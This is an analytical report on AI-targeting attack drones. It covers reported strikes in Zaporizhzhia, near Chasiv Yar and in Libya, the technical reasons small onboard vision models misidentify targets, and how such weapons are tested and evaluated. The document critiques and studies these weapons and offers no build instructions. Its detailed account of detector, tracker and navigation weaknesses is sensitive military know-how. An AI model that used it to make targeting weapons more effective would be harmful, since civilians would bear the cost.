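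Kramer writes that the drone chose its exact target once it got close. That fits how the officials think the system works, but it is hard to reconcile with a crash on the approach. The strike is best described as a killing by a weapon built to select its own target, which may have crashed before it did so.

A human pilot with a clear picture might have steered around the wall, but under the same orders would then have flown into the propane tanks.

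### Why a better detector would not have protected the gas station

When people have chosen a civilian target, better navigation and better detectors make the attack more effective. Suppose Russia sends 10 of these drones to hit propane tanks at gas stations. If 6 reach the right place and half of those detect a tank, 3 drones hit tanks. With a perfect detector, 6 would hit, and with perfect navigation as well, all 10 would.

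The usual accuracy measures would not reveal the problem. Testers count a detection as correct if the detector labels a propane tank as a propane tank, so a campaign aimed entirely at gas stations could have a precision of 100%. The July 6 crash would count as a miss, while hitting the tanks as planned would have counted as a success, even though a propane explosion at a gas station could easily have killed more people.

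The label also doesn't distinguish civilian storage tanks from military ones. A copy of an earlier New York Times article in the AI Incident Database mentions a drone intended to find a target such as an oil-storage tank and hit it without a pilot. From the air, a tank at an army fuel depot may look nearly the same as one behind a filling station, even though the fuel has a different use and different people are nearby.

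Some experts told Kramer that future weapons should be required to carry AI, because software can use camera images to decide whether to strike, while a shell or an unguided bomb hits whatever is below. This argument holds if the software also checks for reasons not to strike. A detector that recognized people and turned the drone away might have prevented deaths at a gas station. The Zaporizhzhia drones seem to have used their cameras only to steer and to find the target, and a commander who sends drones to gas stations has little reason to install such a detector.

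Better navigation might have saved the three people who died by the wall. It would have done nothing for anyone at the pumps.

### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

Ukraine may have used self-targeting drones to kill people about two years before the Zaporizhzhia strike. This is based on a test that Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described to New Scientist at a Ukrainian embassy press event. His claim became public in June 2026.

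According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front line near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar and switched them to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator" mode. The drones then searched for targets and attacked them with no link to an operator, so nobody could watch the video or call a drone back. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. Smith, in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, describes the area as a geofenced kill zone, whose boundaries people had drawn on a map in advance. New Scientist described the mission as a one-off.

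Afterward, human pilots flew drones over the area to see what had happened. They found, in Kokhanovskyy's words, "a couple of soldiers, one truck." This is a weak check, because a pilot who looks later can see bodies and a damaged truck without learning whether the self-targeting drones, other drones or artillery hit them. The pilot also couldn't tell whether the soldiers were wounded or trying to surrender when the self-targeting drones found them.

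The result also falls short of Kokhanovskyy's claim that "we know everything will be dead." If "a couple" means two, the ten drones hit at most three known targets. Several drones may have attacked the same truck, and others may have crashed or found nothing. If one drone hit each target, the hit rate was 3 in 10, but with so few flights the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. One academic told New Scientist that the attack must have shown that keeping people involved was militarily more effective. That is plausible because the test was apparently not repeated, but Ukraine could also have held back for legal or political reasons.

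Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Gerald Mako, a researcher on military AI, writes in Small Wars Journal that it is unlikely to, because Ukraine officially has no weapons that select and attack targets without people, and its rules prohibit using AI in the last stage of an attack. Other officials at the embassy event said that the government was discussing looser rules with defense companies. The drone maker who spoke there had an interest in making his technology sound effective, but he also had a reason not to invent a test that his own government's rules appear to forbid.

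The date of the test is unclear, and everything known about it comes from one man's recollection. Mako puts it around mid-2024. Komersant's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets* also dates it to about two years before June 2026, but adds that it took place during the Ukrainian counteroffensive. Ukraine's counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in the summer of 2023, and by mid-2024 Russian forces were attacking at Chasiv Yar, so either the year or the setting is probably wrong.

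If the account is accurate, the model had to make very few distinctions. A profile of "everything it sees" covers soldiers, medics, prisoners and any civilian who has stayed behind, and a detector that marked all of them as people would be working correctly. The safety of such an attack depends almost entirely on whether the commander was right that only enemy fighters would be inside the boundary throughout the drones' flight.

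Mako also points out that attacks like this are hard to investigate. A drone with no data link may leave no video feed or operator's log, which makes it harder to establish whether the attack was lawful and easier for a state to deny an unlawful one. The Zaporizhzhia drones were an exception because some failed to explode in a city where investigators could collect them. Ukraine had no access to wreckage on the Russian side of the line at Chasiv Yar.

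### Crimea, Libya and the problem of the first case

Ukraine has also tested a self-targeting drone in strikes on occupied Crimea, Mykhailo Fedorov told The New York Times on July 30, 2026. He said the drone chooses targets with no radio connection to a pilot and was not in mass production (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). Ukraine's president had dismissed Fedorov as defense minister two weeks earlier (PBS News, 2026, *Ukraine fights under an interim defense chief after Zelenskyy's contested government shake-up*).

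Fedorov's remark is more authoritative than Kokhanovskyy's because he was in a position to know, but the article on the interview gives no dates, targets or results. Fedorov also listed this weapon among the technologies he might work on if he moved to the private sector, so he may have had a personal reason to speak well of it. Meduza wrote in August that nobody had reported any deaths from the Crimean tests.

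An older claim comes from a March 2021 report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya. It described attacks in 2020 on the retreating forces of Khalifa Haftar, a commander who had tried to capture Tripoli. The panel wrote that drones had hunted down convoys and soldiers. The weapons it named included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. The panel called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon, programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. Many news outlets then reported that a robot had autonomously killed people for the first time.

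The panel's text didn't establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen its own targets. The sentence that mentioned the Kargu-2 also covered remotely piloted drones, which may have carried out some or all of the attacks. The panel identified no strike in which a Kargu-2 had selected the target, and no one killed in such a strike. It also didn't explain how it knew which mode the drones were in. The manufacturer, STM, had advertised the drone's machine learning, but its chief executive said after the report came out that the Kargu-2 cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button. The panel had good grounds for saying that the weapon was in Libya. Five years later, the claim that it chose its own targets there remains unproven, and is mainly useful as an example of how easily a weapon's capability can be reported as something it did.

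Bondar told The New York Times that the Zaporizhzhia strike would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. CNN Brasil shortened this to the first case in which AI-operated equipment had killed people, which would be wrong if Kokhanovskyy's account of Chasiv Yar is true.

Earlier deaths are quite likely, since Russia was reportedly launching V2U drones every day in mid-2025 and CSIS thinks they probably chose their own targets. At the front, a death caused by a V2U looks like one caused by any other small drone. To tell the difference, investigators would need an intact computer with readable files, and the explosive circuit under the Molniya's cover suggests that Russia wants to keep them from getting one.

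## Why do small models on cheap hardware make mistakes?

Small models make mistakes mainly because the images they process in flight differ from those they were trained on. Cheap hardware makes this worse because it produces poor images and can run only small, simplified networks. Investigators can rarely tell from wreckage which error brought a drone down, so the best evidence on causes comes from laboratory tests, mostly on civilian footage. These tests can measure how errors increase as conditions change, but not how often they happen in the war.

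### Images unlike the training images

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives the example of a search-and-rescue drone flying over coasts that look different from those in its model's training photographs. The shift matters because training adjusts a detector's parameters until they produce the right labels for the training pictures, without giving it a definition of a truck. The detector can come to rely on any feature that helps, including the color of the soil, the season or the height of the camera. If one of those features changes, the label may change with it.

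According to CSIS, Ukraine's Avengers team trained its first models early in the war on footage from fixed cameras beside major roads, while Russian columns were driving across the country. After the Russians retreated from the north, their vehicles stopped moving freely in most areas, and the models became less useful. The team switched to drone footage, which showed vehicles at different angles, sizes and resolutions, and had to build new training sets.

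*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens et al., 2026) tested eight families of freely available detectors on 3,316 frames of military footage showing tanks, other vehicles and people. The researchers came from the Dutch institute TNO, the Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg and other organizations. The best detector scored 15.9 out of 100 for average precision, which combines the share of objects a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. Mid-sized detectors score a little over 50 on the same measure with everyday photographs.

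The low scores partly reflect strict scoring. The box a model drew around a tank sometimes left out the gun barrel, which lowered the score even though the model had found the tank. Arms makers also train on military footage, so these are not the scores of a real weapon. But training for one setting can make a model worse in another. After the researchers retrained one detector on drone footage of Chinese cities, its score on aerial images rose from 17.5 to 27.1 on a more lenient version of the measure, while its score on ground-level images fell from 26.9 to 18.9.

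Suitable footage is also hard to get. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) notes that military datasets are often small and sensitive, and that public sources offer little variety. Ukraine has gathered an enormous amount of drone footage since 2022, but Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the Kyiv Independent that it comes mostly from cheap analog cameras. If a model trained on that footage ran on a drone with a better camera, its input would differ from its training data in another way.

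### Small and dark images

Suppose a camera produces an image 640 pixels wide and has a 60-degree field of view. At a distance of 100 meters, its view is about 115 meters wide, so a seven-meter tank spans about 39 pixels and a person half a meter wide spans about 3. At 500 meters, the tank spans only about 8 pixels.

Researchers usually call an object small if it covers less than 32 by 32 pixels. None of the models that Liezenga and colleagues tested reached an average precision of 10 on small objects seen from the air, although every detector they used without retraining scored at least 58 on people who appeared large in the image. Larger networks did better than smaller ones, so a weapon that can carry only a small network is at a disadvantage. A narrower lens or a sharper camera helps, and CSIS reports that recognition now works at an average of 1 kilometer in combat. But a narrower lens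 covers less ground, so the drone has to search for longer.

Darkness can stop detectors from recognizing people altogether. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), a study from an American high school, tested three differently designed detectors on finding people in aerial photographs. In clear daylight they found between 75% and 89% of the people. When the images were darkened to about the level of dim dusk, they found nobody. One of the detectors was also tested on 300 real photographs taken at dusk or at night, and it found 2 of 759 people. These photographs showed city streets, while the detector had been trained on staged rescue scenes, so darkness may not explain the whole failure. After darkened images were added to its training set, the same detector found 19% of the people in the darkest simulated images, but still only 4 of the 759 in the real photographs.

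The detectors gave no sign that anything was wrong. An image without detection boxes looks the same whether the area is empty or the software has missed the people in it. If an attack drone's detector misses a truck this way, the drone is wasted. But if a detector meant to call off an attack when bystanders are present failed to detect them, the drone would continue its attack.

Thermal cameras work in the dark, but detectors that use them make their own mistakes. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) describes a detector that marked aircraft as drones while missing the real drone. In other footage, the contrast of the whole image changed abruptly, probably because the camera adjusted itself, and the detector lost a drone that was still in view. The effect of fog is harder to assess because, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog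 Degradation* (2026), developers mostly build and test drone detectors in clear air.

### Telling a soldier from a civilian

Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that software can distinguish a tank from a human, but that telling a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian, is still unsolved. A figure three pixels wide has no detail that distinguishes them. A sharper picture would help with uniforms, but much of what matters is not visible. Both armies use T-72 tanks, a covered truck looks the same from above whether it carries shells or flour, and a soldier who is surrendering may look much like one who is not.

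In the military test described above, Liezenga and colleagues put military and civilian vehicles into a single class so that they could compare models trained on civilian pictures. The models did not have to tell the two kinds of vehicle apart, and the researchers noted that a human operator would still have to judge whether a detected vehicle was a threat. The low scores therefore come from an easier task than the one an autonomous weapon has to perform.

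Decoys are also difficult because a good one resembles the training pictures of a tank, so a detector that labels it a tank is doing what it was trained to do. CSIS reports that AI software can see through some decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but that models need constant new data as the enemy adapts. Wilson and Donnelly warn in *Artificial Intelligence, Drones and Cyber Warfare* that an opponent can also deceive recognition software. Deception is harder to prepare for than bad weather because an opponent can look for a model's weak points.

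### When most vehicles are civilian

A detector that rarely makes mistakes can still be wrong most of the times it flags a vehicle as military. For example, a detector might flag 95% of military vehicles and 1% of civilian ones in an area where one vehicle in 200 is military. Among 20,000 vehicles, 100 would be military and 19,900 civilian. The detector would flag 95 military vehicles and 199 civilian ones, so only about 32% of the vehicles it flagged would be military. If a drone attacked the first vehicle its detector flagged, it would hit a civilian vehicle about two times out of three.

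The general formula is

precision = (d × p) / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

where d is the share of military vehicles the detector flags, f is the share of civilian vehicles it flags, and p is the share of all vehicles that are military. With d at 95% and f at 1%, precision depends entirely on the traffic:

| Military share of the traffic | How often a flagged vehicle is military |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
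| 1 in 20 | 83% |
| 1 in 200 | 32% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 5% |

This detector would seldom pick the wrong vehicle on a track near the front that civilians have abandoned, but it would usually pick the wrong one on a highway 100 kilometers behind the front. For 95% of its picks to be right where one vehicle in 200 is military, it could flag only about one in 4,000 civilian vehicles. As AI targeting spreads to longer-range drones, the task therefore gets harder even if the models don't get worse.

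### Why a high confidence score can be wrong

A confidence threshold gives good protection only if high scores go with correct labels, and on unfamiliar images they often don't.

Part of the reason is how software calculates the score. In one common design, the network gives each label a raw number, and a formula turns these numbers into shares that add up to 100%. For example, if the labels are tank, truck and car, an image of a combine harvester might produce the raw numbers 4, 1 and 0. The formula raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each number and divides each result by their sum, which gives "tank" a confidence of about 94%. This means only that the harvester resembles the training tanks far more than the training trucks or cars, because the formula leaves no share for "none of these." Other designs score each label separately and can give an unfamiliar object low scores for every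 label, but they also learned how to score from the training images.

A confidence threshold failed badly in Vinaykumar and Kamasani's study. One detector marked a person only when its confidence was at least 96%. On clear images, it raised 33 false alarms, and 97% of its marks were right. With simulated sun glare added, it raised 655 false alarms, all of which passed the 96% threshold, and only 51% of its marks were right.

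### How a lock moves to the wrong object

A tracker searches for whatever looks most like its target, so its lock can move to a similar object, called a distractor, that passes close by. *Semantic-Aware Temporal Adaptation for UAV Anti-UAV Tracking* (2026) describes a tracker that sometimes settled on a look-alike or a patch of background and produced a plausible but wrong position. Trackers designed to resist distractors also fail. *Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking* (2025) describes one that followed a white rabbit through nearly half of a video before losing it against an avalanche.

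The risk grows when the target disappears from view. *Breaking Smooth-Motion Assumptions* (2026) found that trackers following several objects in drone video confused them mainly after one had been hidden for a long time or the camera's viewpoint had changed sharply. The hardest scenes were an overpass and the entrance to a campus. A column of identical trucks passing under trees presents the same difficulty. The chief executive of The Fourth Law told the Kyiv Independent that software that locks onto a set of pixels can lose a target in shadows or a treeline, but that his company's software recognizes the target there.

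Software can discard the tracker's output when its confidence drops. Borne, Notin and colleagues built such a check in *Architecture and evaluation protocol for transformer-based visual object tracking in UAV applications* (2026), but acknowledge that it misses cases where the tracker locks onto the wrong object with high confidence. Their results also suggest that fast motion causes more trouble than distractors. When the tracker ran at the speed of an onboard computer, one version kept its box on the target in 68% of the images in videos with distractors, but in only 32% in videos with fast motion. Distractors may still be the greater danger to bystanders, because a drone that switches targets flies into something nobody chose, while one that loses its target may crash in a field.

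### How a drone gets lost

A drone that navigates visually needs distinctive ground and stored pictures that still match it. Many places look alike over forest, open fields or snow, and shelling can destroy the buildings that the software uses as landmarks.

Gao, Xing and colleagues (2026) express this as a subtraction in *Localization Is Sufficient for GPS-Denied Aerial Navigation*. For each camera image, they subtract the mismatch between image and map at the true position from the mismatch at a wrong position. A positive result is evidence against the wrong position, and the evidence adds up as the drone flies on. If the mismatch is 5 at the wrong position and 2 at the true one, each image adds 3 points of evidence. If bombing raises the mismatch at the true position to 5, each image adds nothing. A detour won't help if the map is equally outdated everywhere the drone can reach.

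The researchers simulated flights over aerial and satellite photographs. When the map was typically about three years old, with ordinary changes in season, plants, shadows and buildings, a method that committed to a single estimate of its position reached the goal 51% of the time. When the map showed a place before a natural disaster and the drone flew over it afterward, the success rate fell to 8%. The method followed the right route for the wrong starting point, and nothing in the system detected the error. A method that tracked many possible positions succeeded 91% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second, but it too stayed lost over uniform forest. The simulations left out camera tilt and blur, which would make real flights harder, and motion sensors, which many drones could use to limit their errors.

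Darkness causes a similar mismatch. *An Open Panoramic Aerial Robot* (2026) tested software that compares a drone's view with stored images of known places. By day, the right place was among the five best matches 90.8% of the time. When night views were compared with daytime images, the best result at one site was 23.8%. Storing images taken at night helped, with a best result of 77.8% at another site. A match counted as right if it was within 10 meters, an error that could still put a drone on the wrong side of a building.

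Rain can interfere with a drone's camera even when the ground below has not changed. In a demonstration in western Ukraine, the software on a D4 attack drone had to find a civilian car using pictures taken by a V-BAT reconnaissance drone. Light rain began shortly after launch, blurred the D4's camera and sent it off course for some 20 minutes, according to the Kyiv Independent. The operators did not intervene, and the drone eventually corrected itself and found the car. A drone flying at 30 meters a second would cover 36 kilometers in 20 minutes. In December 2026, 24 Канал reported that frost was icing up drones' cameras and sensors and draining 30% of their battery charge.

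Some of these problems have partial solutions. *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments* (2026) describes software that matches the shapes of buildings to a map of their outlines. Outlines change less with the seasons than colors do, but the method works only where there are buildings. Russia is photographing terrain for its missiles and drones, and an expert quoted in UNN's *Нечутливі до РЕБ, але залежні від баз даних* (2026) said that mass use of the technology depends on building up this database. Night flights may become easier too. Stanovych reports in *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground* (2026) that an adviser to Ukraine's president raised the possibility of dimming road and highway lights if such drones attack en masse at night, which suggests that lit roads could serve as landmarks.

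### What compression costs

Developers often shrink a network further before loading it onto a drone. One method, quantization, rounds the network's numbers so that they can be stored in fewer bits. Going from the standard 32 bits to 8 leaves each number only 256 possible values instead of billions, but the network then needs about a quarter of the memory and usually runs faster.

Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025), in *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, measured how much accuracy five sizes of a YOLO detector lost. They also added random noise, the speckle that cheap cameras and weak video signals produce. The table gives average precision out of 100, with the scores for noisy images calculated from the percentage losses they reported.

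| Detector | Clean images | Clean images, 8-bit | Noisy images | Noisy images, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 40.5 | 33.3 | 16.5 | 13.1 |
| Largest | 55.1 | 52.0 | 40.1 | 34.0 |

The largest detector did about as well on noisy images as the smallest did on clean ones. The smallest lost the most from rounding and from noise, and the two together cut its score to a third of the original. Rounding to 16 bits barely lowered scores, so a developer with a slightly better computer can avoid most of the loss from rounding.

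Average accuracy can also hide a large loss in one class. In *MCAQ-YOLO*, Seo, Elbasani and Lee (2025) found that very low precision, between 3 and 6 bits, reduced accuracy on construction-site images by 15–18% for the class "person" but by only 4–6% for rigid objects such as helmets. People bend, wear different clothes and stand half hidden behind things, so recognizing them takes finer detail. In a weapon, a compressed detector could likewise still find tanks but be worse at finding the people next to them.

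Pruning, which removes the parameters that seem to matter least, can have a similar effect. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) summarizes research in which pruned image classifiers kept their overall accuracy while a few classes and unusual examples accounted for most of the loss. If nine classes stay at 90% accuracy and a tenth falls from 90% to 60%, the average drops by only 3 points. Developers can avoid some of this damage. In small networks that detect intrusions into computer systems, the same paper traced most of it to a flaw in the pruning procedure that they can fix.

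### Delay, heat and the missing second opinion

A drone flying at 30 meters a second covers 3 meters in 100 milliseconds. If its software takes that long to process an image, the drone has moved 3 meters by the time the software can act on it. This delay matters little in a straight dive at a parked tank, but much more when the drone or the target turns.

Borne and colleagues measured how delay affects tracking. Under the usual laboratory method, in which the tracker processes every image without delay, one tracker stayed on its target in 82.8% of images. When the researchers slowed it to 10 images a second, the speed they observed on a Jetson AGX Orin computer set to 30 watts, the figure fell to 63.9%. Software that predicted the target's movement between images raised it to 69.8%. On another set of videos, the same slowdown caused a drop of only 1.4 points, so the effect of delay depends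 heavily on the scene.

The 30 watts in that test exceed the Jetson Orin Nano's maximum of 25. Drawing more power speeds up the software but also heats the module, and most processors slow down when they overheat. A drone that performs well in a short test on a cool day may therefore respond more slowly late in a long summer flight.

Tight limits on time and power also make it hard for a drone to run a second model that checks the first. Suppose a second detector has the same error rates as the one in the traffic example, and the drone attacks only if both flag a vehicle. If their mistakes were independent, they would both flag 90% of military vehicles but only one civilian vehicle in 10,000, and precision would rise from 32% to 98%. But if the second detector also flags half the civilian vehicles that the first one flags, precision rises only to about 48%.

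A cheap board leaves little time for even a weak check of this kind. Ultralytics measured 39 milliseconds per image for its smallest current model on an ordinary processor. At that speed, one detector can process about 25 images a second, and running two would cut that to about 13. A Jetson could run two small detectors, but if both were trained on the same pictures, they would probably misidentify many of the same vans.

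### The same mistake across a fleet

Drones that run the same model tend to make the same mistake in the same conditions, whereas human pilots differ in skill and attention and so tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each of 100 drones has a 5% chance of choosing the wrong target on a given day. If their errors are independent, about 5 drones will choose wrongly that day, and almost never more than 15. But if they all work perfectly except in a certain kind of evening light, which occurs on one day in 20, all 100 will choose wrongly on that day, even though the average error rate is still 5%.

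Buying drones from several manufacturers may give limited protection against mistakes, because their models can share weaknesses. The Kyiv Independent reports that much of Ukraine's visual AI relies on open-source software such as YOLOv8, so products with different names may share a starting point and many training images. Detectors with different designs can also fail on the same images. In Vinaykumar and Kamasani's darkest images, all three detectors found nobody, and retraining one of them from two new random starting points made no difference. Compression can also give models similar weaknesses. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that two methods of heavy pruning damaged largely the same classes, with a correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean the same ranking of classes by damage.

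Using different detectors in a fleet still has some value. In the mildest darkness that Vinaykumar and Kamasani simulated, one detector found 45% of the people in one set of images, while another found none. A fleet that used both would have found some of the people.

Shared software also makes flaws faster to fix. Developers can retrain the model and copy it to every drone, which is much quicker than retraining hundreds of pilots. But they have to find the flaw first, which is harder when drones fly without a data link.

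## How are they tested, and how much can a test show?

A good test program can show that an autonomous weapon seldom fails in the conditions tested, but not that the worst mistakes are very rare. Showing that would take thousands of flights in each kind of weather and terrain, and testers would have to repeat much of the work whenever the developer changed the model.

Some of the most detailed public guidance comes from the United States and Britain. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes 29 methods and warns that no single one produces enough evidence. Methods must simplify to cover huge numbers of situations, while the most realistic tests are too slow and expensive to run often. Testers should therefore start with single parts, such as the detector and its camera, and work up to the whole weapon operated by soldiers.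 *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) organizes the results under explicit claims, each with its own evidence. For an attack drone, one claim might be that, over open farmland by day, it dives at a civilian vehicle on fewer than one flight in 1,000.

### Writing down the conditions and the tolerable error

A claim like that is only as clear as its conditions, so people have to write them down before testing begins. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), better known as JSP 936, requires a clear description of the operating context, including how the training and test data should be distributed, and advises developers to say in advance what performance would be acceptable. "The drone reliably recognizes military vehicles" is useless as a requirement because no result could contradict it. A testable version would specify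 the season, time of day, weather, terrain, the drone's height and speed, and the share of civilian traffic, and would set a maximum rate for each kind of mistake.

Different kinds of mistakes need separate limits because they do different damage. A drone that overlooks half the trucks it flies over wastes money, but one that finds every truck and attacks a bus on one flight in 50 is far more dangerous, even though it could easily have the better overall accuracy score. The Department of Defense suggests tracking major failures, minor failures, losses of control and incorrect decisions over time.

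This step takes little effort and exposes some gaps immediately. A team that writes "all year round" may notice that it has no pictures of snow. But the list will leave out any condition that nobody on the team thought of. The UK ministry partly addresses this gap by requiring developers to demonstrate that the model behaves safely when it receives inputs outside the stated conditions. For an attack drone, that should mean giving up the attack instead of picking the nearest thing that looks like a truck.

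### Images the developers have never seen

The next test uses images kept out of training. Under the US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of military AI, developers train a model on one set of images, tune it on another and check it on a third, which they share with the testers. The testers also keep a set that shares no images with the others and that the developers never see. This set must include unfamiliar examples as well as familiar ones. Britain likewise requires data for a separate verification team, which should collect that data separately where possible.

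The secrecy matters because the model that scores best out of many may owe part of its score to luck. Suppose a company trains 20 models that would each label 80% of new images correctly, and tests them all on the same 100 images. If their errors are unrelated, the best model will probably score about 87%. The company might honestly report that figure, but the model would still label only 80% of new images correctly.

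The number of images can also be misleading. A camera that records 30 images a second collects 3,000 in 100 seconds, nearly all of them showing the same few vehicles in the same light. If a developer shuffles those images and sets some aside for testing, they will be almost identical to the training images, and the test will mostly measure what the model has memorized. It's safer to hold out whole flights, places and months.

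Image tests are fast. A small detector on an ordinary processor takes 39 milliseconds per image, so testers can run 10,000 images in six and a half minutes. They can then break down the results by target, distance and light to see where the detector is weak. But these tests don't show how well the weapon steers or tracks a moving target, or how the detector performs in conditions nobody has filmed.

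### The computer that will actually fly

Developers usually train a model on powerful machines and may compress it before putting it on the drone, which can make it less accurate. The Department of Defense therefore tells testers to consider the effects of compression and conversion. The UK Ministry of Defence requires an analysis of the differences whenever a developer demonstrates performance on anything other than the final system, and gives different computing hardware as an example.

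The simplest check is to rerun all the hidden images on the drone's own computer and compare each answer with the earlier one, since an average can hide a large drop in accuracy for one class. Testers can also check whether decisions arrive soon enough by connecting the computer to a simulator that sends it images in real time, which the US guidebook calls processor-in-the-loop testing. Running this test in summer heat for as long as a real flight will also show whether the computer slows down as it warms up.

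Parts that work separately can fail together. For example, the detector may draw a correct box around a moving truck but deliver it so late that the tracker locks onto the patch of road where the truck used to be. A bench test can catch this, but it can't catch failures caused by a wet lens, a vibrating camera mount or a gust of wind unless someone simulates those conditions.

### What simulation and proof can add

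Simulation is the only way to test a weapon in a very large number of situations. The Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could face billions to trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, background clutter and enemy action. For example, 20 factors with only three settings each give about 3.5 billion combinations.

The guidebook describes simulators that run faster than real time and can examine trillions of scenarios. Simulating a trillion one-minute flights, even of a simple drone, would occupy 10,000 computers for almost two years if each ran 100 times faster than real time. Some onboard software works properly only at normal speed, and the same job would then take 190 years. A million flights is more practical, since the 10,000 computers could finish them in under two hours at normal speed.

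A simulator tests only the conditions its makers included. Suppose rain on the lens affects 10% of real flights, the drone fails on half of those, and the simulator leaves it out. The drone could pass a million simulated flights and still fail on at least 5% of real ones. More simulated flights wouldn't reveal the problem, so testers have to compare the simulator with physical tests and correct it. The Department of Defense recommends using simulation to complement live testing, not replace it.

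Computer-generated pictures also make testing harder, because a model may rely on details that people don't notice. The UK ministry advises checking how the model responds to such data, as well as how realistic it looks. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was trained in virtual reality, according to an expert Kramer quotes. If its makers also tested it that way, they learned little about whether it could recognize a real propane tank.

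Simulation is probably most useful for choosing which cases to test in flight. The Department of Defense advises concentrating live tests on cases between those where the model is already known to fail and those where it is known to succeed easily. This finds problems faster, but the share of failures in those flights doesn't estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, because the testers deliberately chose difficult flights.

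In formal verification, engineers describe the software mathematically and prove, rather than test, that it has some property for every possible input. They might prove that the steering program never commands a course across a boundary on the map. The proof would apply only to the position the software has calculated, so if that position is wrong, the drone could cross the real boundary even though the proof is valid.

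Nobody can prove in the same way that a detector recognizes trucks, because nobody has a mathematical definition of what a truck looks like. Researchers can sometimes prove that a small network keeps its label when every pixel gets slightly brighter or darker. Such a proof is useful and easier to get for small models than for frontier models, but it doesn't cover a truck under a camouflage net. The Department of Defense acknowledges that formal methods take a lot of resources for large systems and may not suit complex interactions with the physical world. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing on AI that helps people choose targets, similarly concludes that militaries have to judge reliability mainly through simulation and operational testing, which give only a partial picture. The same reasoning applies to a weapon that chooses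 targets itself.

### NORDA's car and other range tests

Range tests include real wind, cameras and motion, but the testers still control what happens. The New York Times described one such test in detail, a NORDA Dynamics trial in western Ukraine in which a drone repeatedly dived at a black S.U.V. The company sent a driver with a two-way radio along the edges of some fields. After the first dive, the pilot took the drone up to more than 500 feet and locked on again. The chase went on for another half hour.

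Each of the trial's easy conditions removed a particular difficulty. Daylight gave the car a clear outline. Because nothing blocked the view, the tracker never had to find the car again after losing it. No similar vehicle was nearby for the lock to jump to, and slow driving gave the software more time to react.

The trial left three other things untested. The radio link kept working, so the trial didn't show how the drone would behave under jamming. The pilot took over just before each impact, so the trial didn't show where the drone would have hit. The pilot also chose the target, so the trial didn't test target selection by the software. At one point he turned the camera toward the van he was sitting in, and the software briefly gave him the option of locking onto that too. This was normal behavior, because the software can't tell whose van it is.

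A more demanding series would add one difficulty at a time: a second black car, then a row of trees, then dusk, then a jammer. This makes it easier to tell what caused a failure. Testers can also vary several things at once and arrange the flights so that every pair of conditions, such as dusk and rain, occurs together at least once. A few dozen flights can often cover all the pairs. This is a good way to discover that dusk and rain together are a problem, but one or two flights per pair can't show how often the problem will occur.

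It also helps to record what the software was doing. A drone may hit the right tank because its detector marked the tank's shadow, and a tester who sees only the explosion will count the hit as a success. The Department of Defense recommends tools that record a system's internal decisions, though it notes that these tools cost money and may not explain why a neural network produced a particular output.

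### Soldiers and an opponent

Range tests usually have skilled operators and no enemy. In operational tests, ordinary soldiers use the weapon in a realistic exercise. The Department of Defense wants testers to check whether users can predict what the system will do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and react in time. With a self-targeting drone, users do much of this before launch. A tired soldier may draw the search area too large or leave yesterday's target profile loaded. Engineers testing their own product are unlikely to make these mistakes, so earlier tests tend to miss them.

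The exercise also needs people trying to make the weapon fail. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), US policy calls for tests against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures." An opposing team that adapts, by studying the previous day's attacks and changing its methods, is closer to a real enemy than one that hangs up the same nets every day and so tests only one countermeasure.

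An exercise lasts days or weeks, but a war can last years, which gives the enemy more time to find a weapon's weaknesses. The Department of Defense accepts that testers' assumptions about an enemy may be wrong. A failure rate measured in an exercise is therefore less stable than the failure rate of a motor. Suppose a drone attacks the wrong object on one flight in 1,000, always because of a certain pattern of shadows. If the enemy discovers the pattern and paints it on 500 roofs, the failure will no longer be rare.

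It is unclear how many weapons go through all of these stages. In a cover note to JSP 936, the UK ministry called the directive an "ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, urged the US military to establish a technically grounded framework for AI and autonomous systems, which suggests CNAS thought existing practice fell short.

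### Ambulances, aid convoys and the red cross

Tests can also leave out the red cross, red crescent and red crystal, the emblems that mark medical staff, vehicles and buildings as legally protected from attack. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* argues that these emblems appear to be missing from the data used to train military targeting models, or that the models treat them as background, and that test procedures therefore don't check whether software recognizes them. The Pentagon doesn't specifically require targeting algorithms to recognize aid workers, and it has no clear standard for measuring whether they do.

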